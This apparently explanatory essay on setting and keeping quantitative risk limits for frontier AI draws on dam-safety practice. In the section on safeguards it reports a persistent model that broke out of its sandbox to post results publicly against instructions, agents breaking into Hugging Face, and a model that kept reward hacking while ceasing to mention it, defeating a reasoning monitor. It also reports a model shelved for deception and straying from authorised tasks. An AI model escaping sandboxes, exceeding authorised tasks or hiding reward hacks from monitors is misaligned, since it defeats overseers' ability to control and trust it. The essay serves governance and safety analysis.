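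Anterola and colleagues expect that incident reports required by European and Californian law could supply much of the missing data on cyberattacks. Investigators would still have to work out which attacks had used AI and which would have happened without it. For biological weapons, waiting for enough attacks to score a forecast is not acceptable. Experts could instead predict the results of laboratory trials like Hong and colleagues' before the trials begin. This would test their judgement of what AI enables people to do, but not of how many people would attempt an attack.

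## Do safeguards stay as strong as when they were tested?

A test measures a safeguard only on the day it is run, but a risk limit applies for as long as the system is in use. In the running example, a classifier and account monitoring each stop 95 per cent of attempts and together reduce the risk to half the limit. The risk would exceed the limit if the model became more than twice as dangerous, or if more than twice as many attempts got past both safeguards.

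Several things could make safeguards weaker than they appeared in testing. The developer may update the model or give it new tools, and attackers may learn how to get past the safeguards. Training may teach the model to pass a check without doing what the check was meant to ensure. The safeguards may also fail together more often than the developer assumed.

### How dams change

The risk from a dam also changes over time as concrete cracks, drains clog, and towns grow in the valley below. The Corps reviews the risks of its more dangerous dams at least every ten years. The tenfold margin that Reclamation has generally sought allows for new housing downstream. The Corps also rates the condition of a dam's critical components, and its research and development centre, ERDC, has demonstrated a way to use these ratings to estimate how likely the dam is to perform as expected. This estimate can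 change as the dam wears out.

Most of these changes are slow compared with the time between reviews. If the population downstream grew by 2 per cent a year (an invented figure), the expected number of deaths would rise by 22 per cent between one ten-year review and the next. At that rate, a tenfold margin would last more than a century.

Reviews help only if someone fixes the problems they find. In 2009, the US Army Corps of Engineers rated two Houston dams, both built in the 1940s, as extremely high risk. The dams held when Hurricane Harvey struck in 2017, but the Corps had still not finished repairing them, so people had lived with a known danger for eight years.

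### Attacks on dams

Misuse of AI is more like sabotage of a dam than a flood, because a saboteur might search for the dam's weakest part. Engineers analyse sabotage differently from floods.

USACE's *System Response Functions* explains that, for floods, engineers estimate the probability that a dam fails at each water level. They then multiply it by the yearly probability of that level, which they can estimate from flood records. They have no comparable record of attacks on dams, so they lack the yearly probability of an attack.

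The Corps and the US Department of Homeland Security worked around this gap with IDA, the Institute for Defense Analyses, which developed the Common Risk Model for Dams. The model describes an attack by its adversary, target and method. It combines threat, vulnerability and consequences, but IDA defines even the threat conditionally, as the chance that an adversary attempts a particular attack given that someone attacks one of the dams under assessment. Analysts can also leave out the threat and calculate a conditional risk:

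Conditional risk = P(attack succeeds, if someone attempts it) × harm

Suppose an attack on one dam would succeed one time in ten and kill 1,000 people, and an attack on another would succeed half the time and kill 50. The conditional risks are 100 and 25 deaths per attack, so the first dam should get extra guards first. If the guards cut its figure to 20, a well-informed attacker might switch to the second dam. The largest conditional risk would then have fallen from 100 to 25, not to 20. (All these figures are invented.)

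This method can rank dams and show what a security measure achieves, but it does not estimate how often attacks happen, so it cannot show whether a dam meets a limit of one in 10,000 per year. The analogy with dam safety is therefore weakest for deliberate misuse, because even the dam agencies have no reliable yearly figure for attacks.

An AI developer could use a conditional figure in the same way. In the running example, an attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without safeguards and a 1 in 4 million chance with them. With safeguards, the yearly risk would be a twentieth of the limit if there were two attempts a year and five times the limit if there were 200. The developer can collect evidence about the chance per attempt, but it knows little about how many people will try. It could therefore commit to a limit per attempt and leave estimating the number of attempts to security agencies,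 which have better information.

If a more helpful model led more people to try, the yearly risk would rise even though the developer still met its limit per attempt.

### New models and new tools

AI developers keep retraining their models and connecting them to new tools, whereas engineers normally freeze an aircraft's software after certification. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that these changes can invalidate the evidence in a safety case. The organization responsible for the safety case may not control the changes. For example, if a hospital builds an assistant on another company's model, that company may change the model without notice. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent's surroundings can change between sessions, or even during one.

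An unchanged safeguard can also become less effective when a new model is more persistent than earlier ones. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work alone for very long periods. During one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on an internal channel, but the benchmark's instructions said to post them publicly. Earlier models gave up when the sandbox blocked them, but this one kept trying, found a weakness in the sandbox after about an hour and posted the results on a public website.

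A more persistent model gets more chances to find a flaw. Suppose each hour of trying gives a model a 5 per cent chance of escaping a sandbox. A model that kept trying for two days would escape about 91 per cent of the time. A developer that had tested only with a model that gave up after an hour would badly overestimate the sandbox's strength against the more persistent one.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the failures. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks and added a monitor that checks a whole session instead of one action at a time. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks.

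This is good evidence that a developer can correct failures it has seen, but weaker evidence about new failures, because the replay used situations OpenAI already knew about. The break-in at Hugging Face happened in the same month as the announcement, during tests that OpenAI was not monitoring. In November, EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reported that the incident showed that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

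### Attackers who learn

The tests by AISI and FAR.AI compared how much time or money it took to break different models' safeguards. They did not measure how well the same safeguards held up after attackers had spent months studying them and sharing what they found.

Attackers can do some of their practice on models other than the one they want to misuse. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI models build, defend and test, cites research showing that attacks developed against one model often work on others with a similar structure. Account monitoring by the target model's developer would not detect practice on another company's model.

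A shared way around the safeguards can also raise the risk much faster than a gradual loss of strength. Suppose someone finds a way past both safeguards in the running example and tells a few people. The safeguards still work as well as before against everyone else, but the total risk would go over the limit if more than about one attempt in 400 used the method. At 20 attempts a year, that is one such attempt every 20 years. The developer has to find and block the method before many people learn it, which is why Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer pays for reports of jailbreaks and retrains every day.

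### Training that weakens a check

Developers often look for misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning. One common kind is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. If training penalises the model for writing about shortcuts, it may learn to stop writing about them but keep taking them.

Google found evidence of this in a training run where a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally reached the model's reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give it as an example of why the company does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's longer safety report:

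| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words related to hacking in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with reward hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the model did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who read only the model's reasoning would have concluded that it was behaving better. In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them.

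A monitor that caught every shortcut the model mentioned, and no others, would have missed 11.2 per cent of shortcuts at the start of training and 36.4 per cent at the end. Its risk reduction factor would have fallen from about 9 to less than 3. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 per cent, about four times as many would have got past the monitor at the end as at the start.

Google analysed a small run that was not part of any production model, so the figures may not apply to other models. But they show that training can make a monitor much weaker even if the monitor itself doesn't change. Training can also teach a model to recognise tests. A developer can reduce the problem by keeping some of its checks completely separate from training and by comparing what the model writes with what it does.

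### Safeguards that fail together

The running example's risk reduction factor of 400 assumes that the classifier and the account monitoring fail independently. Engineers in the nuclear and process industries often adjust such calculations with a beta factor, the share of a safeguard's failures that come from a cause it shares with the others. For example, two pumps may share a power supply, or the same technician may have adjusted both wrongly.

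If each safeguard fails with probability q, and a share β of the failures affects both, then:

P(both fail) = βq + ((1 − β)q)²

The first term covers shared failures, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. Suppose 10 per cent of the failures in the running example are shared. Both safeguards then fail in 0.5 per cent of cases from a shared cause and in about 0.2 per cent by coincidence. The total is 0.7 per cent, compared with 0.25 per cent if the failures were fully independent. The risk reduction factor falls from 400 to about 142, and the residual risk rises to 1.4 in 100,000 per year, which is over the limit. To stay within the limit, the developer would have to keep the shared portion below about 5.5 per cent of failures.

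More safeguards with the same weakness would hardly help:

| Number of safeguards, each stopping 95% of attempts | Risk reduction factor if they are independent | Factor if 10% of failures affect all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 142 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 196 |
| 4 | 160,000 | Just under 200 |

The factor in the last column can never exceed 200, because the shared failures alone let through one attempt in 200. Replacing one of the original two safeguards with a weaker one that fails independently would be more useful. Even if the new safeguard stopped only 90 per cent of attempts, the factor would be 200, which is what the limit requires.

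AI safeguards can fail together for many reasons. A developer may use similar models for the assistant, the classifier that screens its answers and the monitor that checks its actions, and train all three on similar examples. An unusual wording that none of the examples covers could then get past all of them.

Experiments on software support this concern. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that 27 versions of a program, written separately by different people, failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* reports that Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 versions in three programming languages, written by five AI coding agents running on 23 models, and again found that many failed together. The paper also cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, and that a model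 acting as a judge favours models similar to itself. If so, the beta factor could rise from one generation of safeguards to the next even as each safeguard improves.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, checked seven methods of making models behave as intended against seven general conditions that might defeat them, such as a model learning early in training to hide its aims, to see which failures the methods share. Three methods that fit easily into current training practice had nearly all the same weaknesses: training on human ratings, training on ratings from another AI model, and using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Two other methods, making AI models debate in front of a judge and directly changing a model's internal representations, complemented each other much better. Only one of the seven conditions clearly threatened both.

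Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They reasoned about which methods might fail together but did not measure how often they do, so a developer can use their table to choose which combinations to test, but not to get a beta factor. The two safeguards in the running example may also have less in common than two classifiers would, because account monitoring can use payment records and usage patterns as well as text.

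The developer can estimate the beta factor by running the same trial attacks against both safeguards. If each lets through 50 attacks in 1,000, two or three should get past both if the safeguards fail independently, compared with about seven if the beta factor is 10 per cent. But the result depends on the testers' methods. Attackers deliberately look for a method that defeats every safeguard at once, whereas machines share failures by accident, so the beta factor may be higher in real use than in the test and may rise over time.

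### Keeping the safety case up to date

A safety case for a changing system needs to specify when its evidence stops being valid. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) recommends a new assessment at regular intervals, after major changes and whenever someone identifies a risk that the original assessment may have missed.

*Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) explains that a manufacturer of medical AI can describe planned changes in its first application to regulators, along with how it will make and monitor them. Changes that follow the plan, such as retraining with additional data, then need no new approval. A frontier developer could similarly specify that its safety case covers daily retraining of a safeguard classifier but expires if the model gets access to a new kind of tool. This would work less well for new models,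 whose abilities the developer may discover only after training.

Cârlan and colleagues go further and propose a dynamic safety case that developers revise as operating data come in. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, the proposal links claims to live measurements called safety performance indicators and partly automates the revisions. In the running example, the claim that the classifier stops 95 per cent of attempts could depend on a weekly set of trial attacks. If the result fell below an agreed level, software would flag that claim and every claim that relies on it, and staff would have to respond.

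Such a system can only be as good as its indicators. In Google's training run, an indicator based on what the model said would have improved while the model's behaviour got worse. Measurements inside the company don't show how many people are planning an attack. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated their proposal on a template for cyber risk. That demonstration shows how the parts fit together, but not whether the system would catch a real loss of protection.

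Developers also need to say which result would make them act. Google DeepMind's policy says that its safety cases and safeguards "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* supports the monitoring but asks for more detail on what would make an update necessary. OpenAI has a more specific rule that a training run pauses if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, but this measures how staff respond rather than how strong the safeguards are.

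### How quickly developers must correct problems

A developer can calculate when it must act if it knows roughly how fast the risk is growing. Let m be the safety margin, the limit divided by the current risk, and let d be the time in which the risk doubles. Then:

Time until the risk reaches the limit = d × log₂(m)

The running example has a twofold margin, so the risk reaches the limit after one doubling. With a tenfold margin, it takes about 3.3 doublings. If the risk doubled every four months (an invented rate), these margins would last four months and about 13 months. The developer has to notice the growth and finish correcting it within that time. The safety case should expire before the margin runs out unless new evidence supports it.

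The same calculation gives a trigger level, the estimated risk at which the developer must start to act. The table assumes a limit of 10 in a million per year and a risk that doubles every four months:

| Time needed for a correction | Trigger level | Consequence for the running example, where the risk starts at 5 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 8.4 in a million | The developer has three months before it must act |
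| 2 months | 7.1 in a million | The developer has two months |
| 4 months | 5 in a million | The developer must start work on the day of release |
| 8 months | 2.5 in a million | The developer needs a larger margin before it can release the model |

The developer also has to detect when the risk has reached the trigger. If the safeguards still fail independently, a residual risk of 7.1 in a million means each lets through about 6 per cent of attempts instead of 5. To have an 80 per cent chance of noticing that difference, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the developer would need about 3,000 trial attacks on a safeguard. With a tenfold margin, each safeguard would at first let through only about 2.2 per cent, and about 140 trial attacks would be enough to detect a rise to 6 per cent. A large margin therefore gives the developer more time and makes a loss of protection easier to detect.

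Margins help much less when safeguards fail suddenly, as they might after someone publishes a jailbreak that defeats all of them. The risk then jumps to its inherent level until the developer fixes the problem. If this happens f times a year and each correction takes c years, the average risk stays within the limit only if:

f × c × inherent risk + ordinary residual risk ≤ limit

In the running example, the safeguards could be out of action for a total of about 22 hours a year. If the developer took a month to correct each complete failure, this limit would allow only one failure every 33 years. Even if the safeguards were perfect the rest of the time, the limit would only double, to about 44 hours a year.

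The calculation assumes that attackers can exploit a failure immediately. If an attack takes months, the developer has more time to respond, which is why Clymer and colleagues could allow their hypothetical developer a month.

Correction time also includes the time it takes to notice the problem. Anthropic overlooked its model's break-in for seven months, and a delay that long would exceed the running example's yearly allowance many times over. A developer that can't respond within hours would have to reduce the inherent risk instead, for example by limiting what the model can do or who can use it.

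### Measuring how safeguards change

Developers could measure most of the quantities in these formulas. Each month, outside testers would attack the same version of a released model with the latest known methods and some new ones. They would record how many attacks got past each safeguard, how many got past all of them, and how long the developer took to notice and fix each failure. Some testers should be new each time, so the results do not depend on one team's habits. The developer would not train on the testers' private methods until it had recorded the results.

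Records from several developers over a few years would show whether safeguards weaken gradually or fail suddenly. If protection declined gradually, and developers consistently corrected it before the risk reached the limit, they could treat safeguards much as engineers treat an ageing dam, with regular reviews and a generous margin. If complete failures happened several times a year and took weeks to correct, a risk reduction factor measured before release would be a poor guide to the risk over the following year. The yearly estimate would have to be based mainly on how often safeguards failed and for how long.

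## Who sets the limit, and what happens when it is exceeded?

Regular tests could show that the risk from a model had risen above a limit, but someone has to choose the limit and act on the result. AI developers do both for their own models, as the Bureau of Reclamation does for its own dams.

The bureau's situation also differs from an AI developer's in other ways. The bureau answers for a whole portfolio of dams, ranks them, and can lower a reservoir while a repair waits without losing customers to a competitor. The people living below its dams help elect the government it belongs to. A developer answers only for its own models and may lose business by holding one back. Its models can endanger people all over the world, most of whom have no say in its decisions.

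In many other industries, the limit is set outside the organisation that creates the risk. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, find that government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. Companies then have to show that they meet it. American nuclear operators must keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below one in 10,000 per year, while the French limit is one in 100,000. The two governments had access to the same engineering knowledge but chose different limits, because the choice also depends on how much risk a society will accept.

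### What the law requires

As of December 2026, the main laws on frontier AI do not specify a tolerable probability of catastrophe. The EU's AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, but it sets no numerical limit on either. Developers of the most capable models can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. A company that signs the code must write its own criteria for accepting a risk and apply them with a safety margin.

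Ziosi and colleagues explain that the safety margin is there because the model may improve after the assessment, the tests may have missed some of its abilities, and users may find ways around the safeguards. If the risk is still unacceptable, the company should add safeguards, hold the model back or withdraw it. If it goes ahead, it has to give its reasons in a report. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies' policies often contain no safety margin.

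California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set severity thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage. SB 53 covers any "foreseeable and material" risk of such an event but sets no probability threshold. HSE's criterion for major industrial sites also starts at 50 deaths, but it includes a yearly frequency. Two AI developers could accept risks that differ by a factor of 1,000 without either breaking a numerical limit in SB 53.

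California's legislators deliberately left this open. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as a response to the dilemma that regulating early may entrench bad policies, while waiting may leave people unprotected. The law therefore leaves it to companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives public bodies powers to check what they say. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

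This approach should produce evidence that a regulator would need before setting a numerical risk limit. Until then, companies rely on their own policies. OpenAI (2026), for example, still describes its Preparedness Framework, which has no numerical risk limit, as the foundation of its approach.

### Ten developers, one limit each

The running example limits the risk of an attack that kills 1,000 people to 1 in 100,000 per year. Ten developers that each impose exactly that much risk would all meet the limit, but their combined risk would be about 1 in 10,000 per year.

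Dam agencies also apply their limits to each dam separately and do not tighten them when someone builds another. This does less harm with dams than with AI, because most people live below only one or two dams, while everyone is exposed to all ten AI developers. A limit for each developer therefore does not protect anyone from their combined risk.

How much the risks from different models add up depends on what attackers do. If each of ten models attracts its own 20 attempts a year, the total risk is 1 in 10,000. If the same 20 groups divide evenly among ten equally well-protected models, the total stays at 1 in 100,000. If they all look for the model with the weakest safeguards, the total depends mostly on the least careful developer. The risk of accidents increases with each additional model, regardless of what attackers do.

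A regulator could instead set a single risk budget for the industry and divide it among developers. If the budget were 1 in 100,000 and split into ten equal shares, each developer would get 1 in a million. The developer in the running example would then have to reduce its risk by a factor of 2,000 instead of 200. Its two safeguards reduce risk by a factor of 400, so its remaining risk would be five times its share. To meet its share, each safeguard would have to stop almost 98 per cent of attempts instead of 95 per cent.

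If a regulator divides a risk budget equally among ten developers, an eleventh entering the market shrinks each share, and the original ten have to strengthen their safeguards even though their models have not changed. The regulator could avoid this by reserving part of the budget for newcomers, or it could let companies trade their shares, so that those able to reduce risk cheaply would reduce it more. Either arrangement would require risk estimates that both the companies and the regulator trusted.

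A budget covering several kinds of harm would be even harder. Developers mostly judge each danger separately, and Ziosi and colleagues find little research on whether older methods of adding up risks would work for frontier AI. Some industries allow one risk to rise if another falls by at least as much. That works when both risks are measured in deaths, but it is much less clear how large a fall in online fraud would make up for a slightly higher chance of an epidemic.

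### Marginal risk

Many developers judge a new model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds, instead of the total. Koessler and colleagues think this is usually right for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, as long as the limit is an absolute amount rather than a percentage. A 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. Murray and colleagues point out that dangers AI creates, such as losing control of a model, have no baseline to subtract.

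The baseline used to measure added risk can matter more than the limit. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a world without modern AI with one that already contains the most dangerous models available. Suppose a rule allows each new model to add 1 in 100,000 to the annual risk (an invented figure). If each model is compared with those already available, 20 releases could each meet the rule, and together they would add 1 in 5,000. The second release would break the rule if the baseline were a world without AI. A rule that allowed each model to raise the existing risk by 5 per cent would let the total double after 15 releases. The paper finds that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use.

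Some developers go further and compare themselves with their competitors. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety policies did so in some form. Anthropic said in its policy at the time that it might lower its safeguards if another company crossed a threshold without equivalent ones, because the extra risk from doing so "would be small". Anthropic promised that it would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Google DeepMind said in its policy that some safeguards are much less valuable to society unless the whole industry adopts them.

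The running example shows why developers find this persuasive. Suppose the developer withdraws its model, and all 20 groups switch to a competitor's equally capable model whose safeguards reduce the risk by a factor of only 100. The developer loses its customers, and the yearly risk rises from 5 in a million to 20 in a million.

But that result depends on all the attackers switching, and Williams, Dreksler and colleagues doubt that all of them would. Some may not know that a more permissive model exists, and others may find it hard to use, especially if they have to run it themselves. An attacker may also get more from two models together than from either alone. When harm comes from ordinary use, as when a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, weaker safeguards expose more people whatever competitors do. And if each poorly controlled model has a 1 per cent chance of escaping control, adding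 a second roughly doubles the chance of an escape.

The company would also have to know how capable its competitor's model is and how well its safeguards work. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it had not yet determined whether its own model had crossed a threshold. It would know much less about a competitor's model, and it would have a commercial reason to conclude that the competitor was less careful.

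Even accurate comparisons could weaken standards. The least careful company sets the baseline, its competitors move towards it, and each can show that its own step made little difference. Koessler and colleagues describe how this can happen before any company has acted recklessly, if each lowers its safeguards because it expects the others to. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its competitor slows the decline but does not stop it, because the competitor can then lower its safeguards further.

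A post on the forum LessWrong, *marginal risk is bs*, compares the reasoning to that of a badly run biological laboratory with a 1 per cent chance each month of starting a pandemic. The laboratory would be no safer if others were just as careless. The post adds that with three to ten leading developers, one company's contribution should be only three to ten times smaller than the total, though a commenter disputes this. Dividing the total by the number of developers is roughly right when the risks are small. But if three developers each had an independent 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe (also an invented figure), the total risk would be 87.5 per cent, and removing one developer would lower it to 75 per cent. That developer's marginal contribution would be only a seventh of the total. A developer's marginal risk therefore looks smaller when the other developers are more dangerous.

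Courts do not always accept the excuse that the harm would have happened anyway. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues give the example of a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would hold all of them liable. It is also hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

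A company can still sensibly use marginal risk to choose between its own options, such as releasing a model to everyone or only to vetted customers. But marginal risk cannot show that the total risk from all companies is tolerable. Someone outside the companies has to add up the risks, measured against a baseline that stays fixed, to show that.

### Who could choose the number

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked experts in autumn 2024 who should set thresholds and how. Of the 379 people invited, 166 took part and rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

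| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence the process of setting thresholds | 1.54 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies should set them for now, and governments later | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts disagreed more strongly with letting companies set their own limits, as they do now, than with any other statement in the survey. They preferred to involve several groups, but agreed much less about what form the limits should take. About a third neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numerical. Experts outside the private sector tended to agree that capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds (0.70), while private-sector experts were neutral (−0.08).

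The experts were also cautious about public opinion. Of nine ways to justify a threshold, they gave the least support to basing it on people's preferences. Of six groups that might provide input, they ranked the public last and academic and research institutions first, though about a quarter of the respondents were academics themselves. The survey had no question on whether thresholds were a good idea, and Schuett and colleagues warn that its questions may have implied that they were.

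A public consultation ran alongside the survey, and one participant objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability." Only 45 people took part, all self-selected, so the consultation provides little evidence of how much risk the wider public would tolerate. To find out, researchers would need to ask a representative sample for a limit, after explaining the benefits of AI, the size of the possible harm and the uncertainty of the estimates. People in different countries might well give different answers.

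Another approach is to derive the number from limits that a society already accepts. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* did this in 2000, in a debate about physics experiments. British radiation policy did not accept a risk above one in a million per year of killing about five people. If the limit has to fall at least in proportion to the number of deaths, the paper reasons, a risk of killing everyone should be below about one in 1,000 trillion per year. The same exercise with other limits gives very different answers:

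| Starting point | Implied limit on the chance of killing everyone |
|---|---|
| Arthur Compton's limit for igniting the atmosphere | 3 in a million in total |
| Reclamation's 2022 limit, which stops falling at one in a million | 1 in a million per year |
| The dam agencies' sloping line, extended to eight billion deaths | 1 in 8 trillion per year |
| British radiation policy | 1 in 1,000 trillion per year |

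Nobody designed the dam limits for human extinction, and no developer could demonstrate a risk anywhere near as low as the last two figures. Precedent can therefore support almost any number for the worst disasters. Precedent is more useful for events that kill tens or thousands of people, where the older limits differ much less. For those events, a regulator could set a provisional limit now and revise it as evidence came in. Elected politicians could then examine a specific risk estimate and say whether they would tolerate that risk, as British ministers did for Canvey Island.

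### What has happened when a model exceeded a limit

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says its members' policies set thresholds at which a company "may" pause release or development until it has sufficient safeguards. Experts in the survey agreed that if a system exceeds a risk threshold, the company should examine it further before release, and most wanted companies to disclose any breach. They disagreed about whether crossing a capability threshold should stop development.

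Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it deceived more and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

This is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up a release because of its own safety tests. It is weaker evidence that companies can be left to regulate themselves, because the company that set the standard also judged the model and could have decided otherwise. OpenAI had treated the first Astra model differently, releasing it with extra safeguards despite its Critical rating for cyber. Anthropic has chosen a third course by keeping Model 2 for internal use.

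These steps resemble the interim measures at dams. Restricting a model to vetted customers, like lowering a reservoir, gives up some of the benefit to reduce the risk while engineers work on a lasting repair. But a dam's owner can lower the water at any time, whereas a developer can reverse only some of its earlier decisions:

| What the developer has done | Can it be reversed? | What remains afterwards |
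|---|---|---|
| Started a training run | Yes, by pausing or ending the run | Saved copies of the model, which someone could steal |
| Used the model internally | Yes | Code, research and later models that it helped to produce |
| Offered access through its own service | Yes, often within hours | Whatever users have already learned or built |
| Published the weights | No | Copies that anyone can run and modify |

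The order of these decisions matters because a developer that starts with a small group of users can still withdraw the model if the risk turns out to be ten times the estimate. If the developer publishes the weights first, it can no longer restrict or withdraw the model, and society can only strengthen its defences. A rule for irreversible steps should therefore require a larger safety margin, or more confidence in the estimate, than a rule for steps the developer can undo.

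Restricting a model to internal use is also a limited safeguard, because it removes the risk of misuse by the public but not the risk from the model's own actions. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were running a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

### The proposal for shared limits

A dam agency can lower a reservoir without worrying that a competitor will raise another. AI developers could get some of the same freedom if they all agreed to stop at the same point. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up.

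On 30 November, OpenAI and its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a related proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

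The suggested metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as someone choosing between eight equally likely words. A lower figure means better prediction. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures to start the process. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki admitting that this gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's progress. Mowshowitz also quotes a METR staff member who prefers perplexity to a limit on computing power, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computers.

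Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published the company's own figures and offered to work on shared measures. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, explains the idea as a set of "common limits" that each company would promise not to cross until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. But perplexity does not measure what a model learns in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, when it learns to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore differ greatly in their ability to break into a computer network. Kaplan also warns that companies could game the measure, and that a limit on perplexity would encourage them to do more reinforcement learning.

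A limit on perplexity is a capability threshold. It doesn't include the probability or severity of harm, so it would not show whether the risk was tolerable. Unlike any existing threshold, however, it would apply to every company that joined, and each would know that the others were bound by it too. The companies would still have to agree on what counts as understanding a model well enough, and on who checks.

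Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation that would place outside evaluators inside AI companies and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests three things such evaluators could track: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee its actions, and how the company uses its computing power. These measures are also signs of danger rather than estimates of risk. Amodei rejects a complete halt, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The same worry applies to any shared limit that leaves some developers out.

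### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Whether one developer's safeguards make the world safer depends largely on where attackers go when that developer strengthens them. Other companies and the police could measure this by counting how many blocked users turn up elsewhere, and how often they succeed, after a company starts vetting its customers or withdraws a model. If nearly all of them switched within weeks, one company's caution would achieve little on its own, and the case for a shared limit would be very strong. If many gave up, a company that lowered its safeguards to match a competitor's would add to the total risk, regardless of its policy.

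Outsiders could also test whether companies can be trusted to set their own limits. Before each release, a developer could register its limit, its estimate of the risk compared with a world without AI, and what it would do if the risk exceeded the limit. A regulator would add up the estimates across the industry. After a few years, outsiders could count how often each developer exceeded its limit, how often it then did what it had promised, and how often it changed the limit instead. If companies mostly kept their promises and the total risk stayed tolerable, a government would have less reason to take over setting the limits. If companies mostly changed their limits, or if they all stayed within them while the total kept rising, a regulator would have to set the limits.

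Neither record would show how much risk people should accept in return for AI's benefits. Experts can estimate what a limit of 1 in 100,000 would cost and how many lives it would save compared with 1 in 10,000, but choosing between the two is a political decision.
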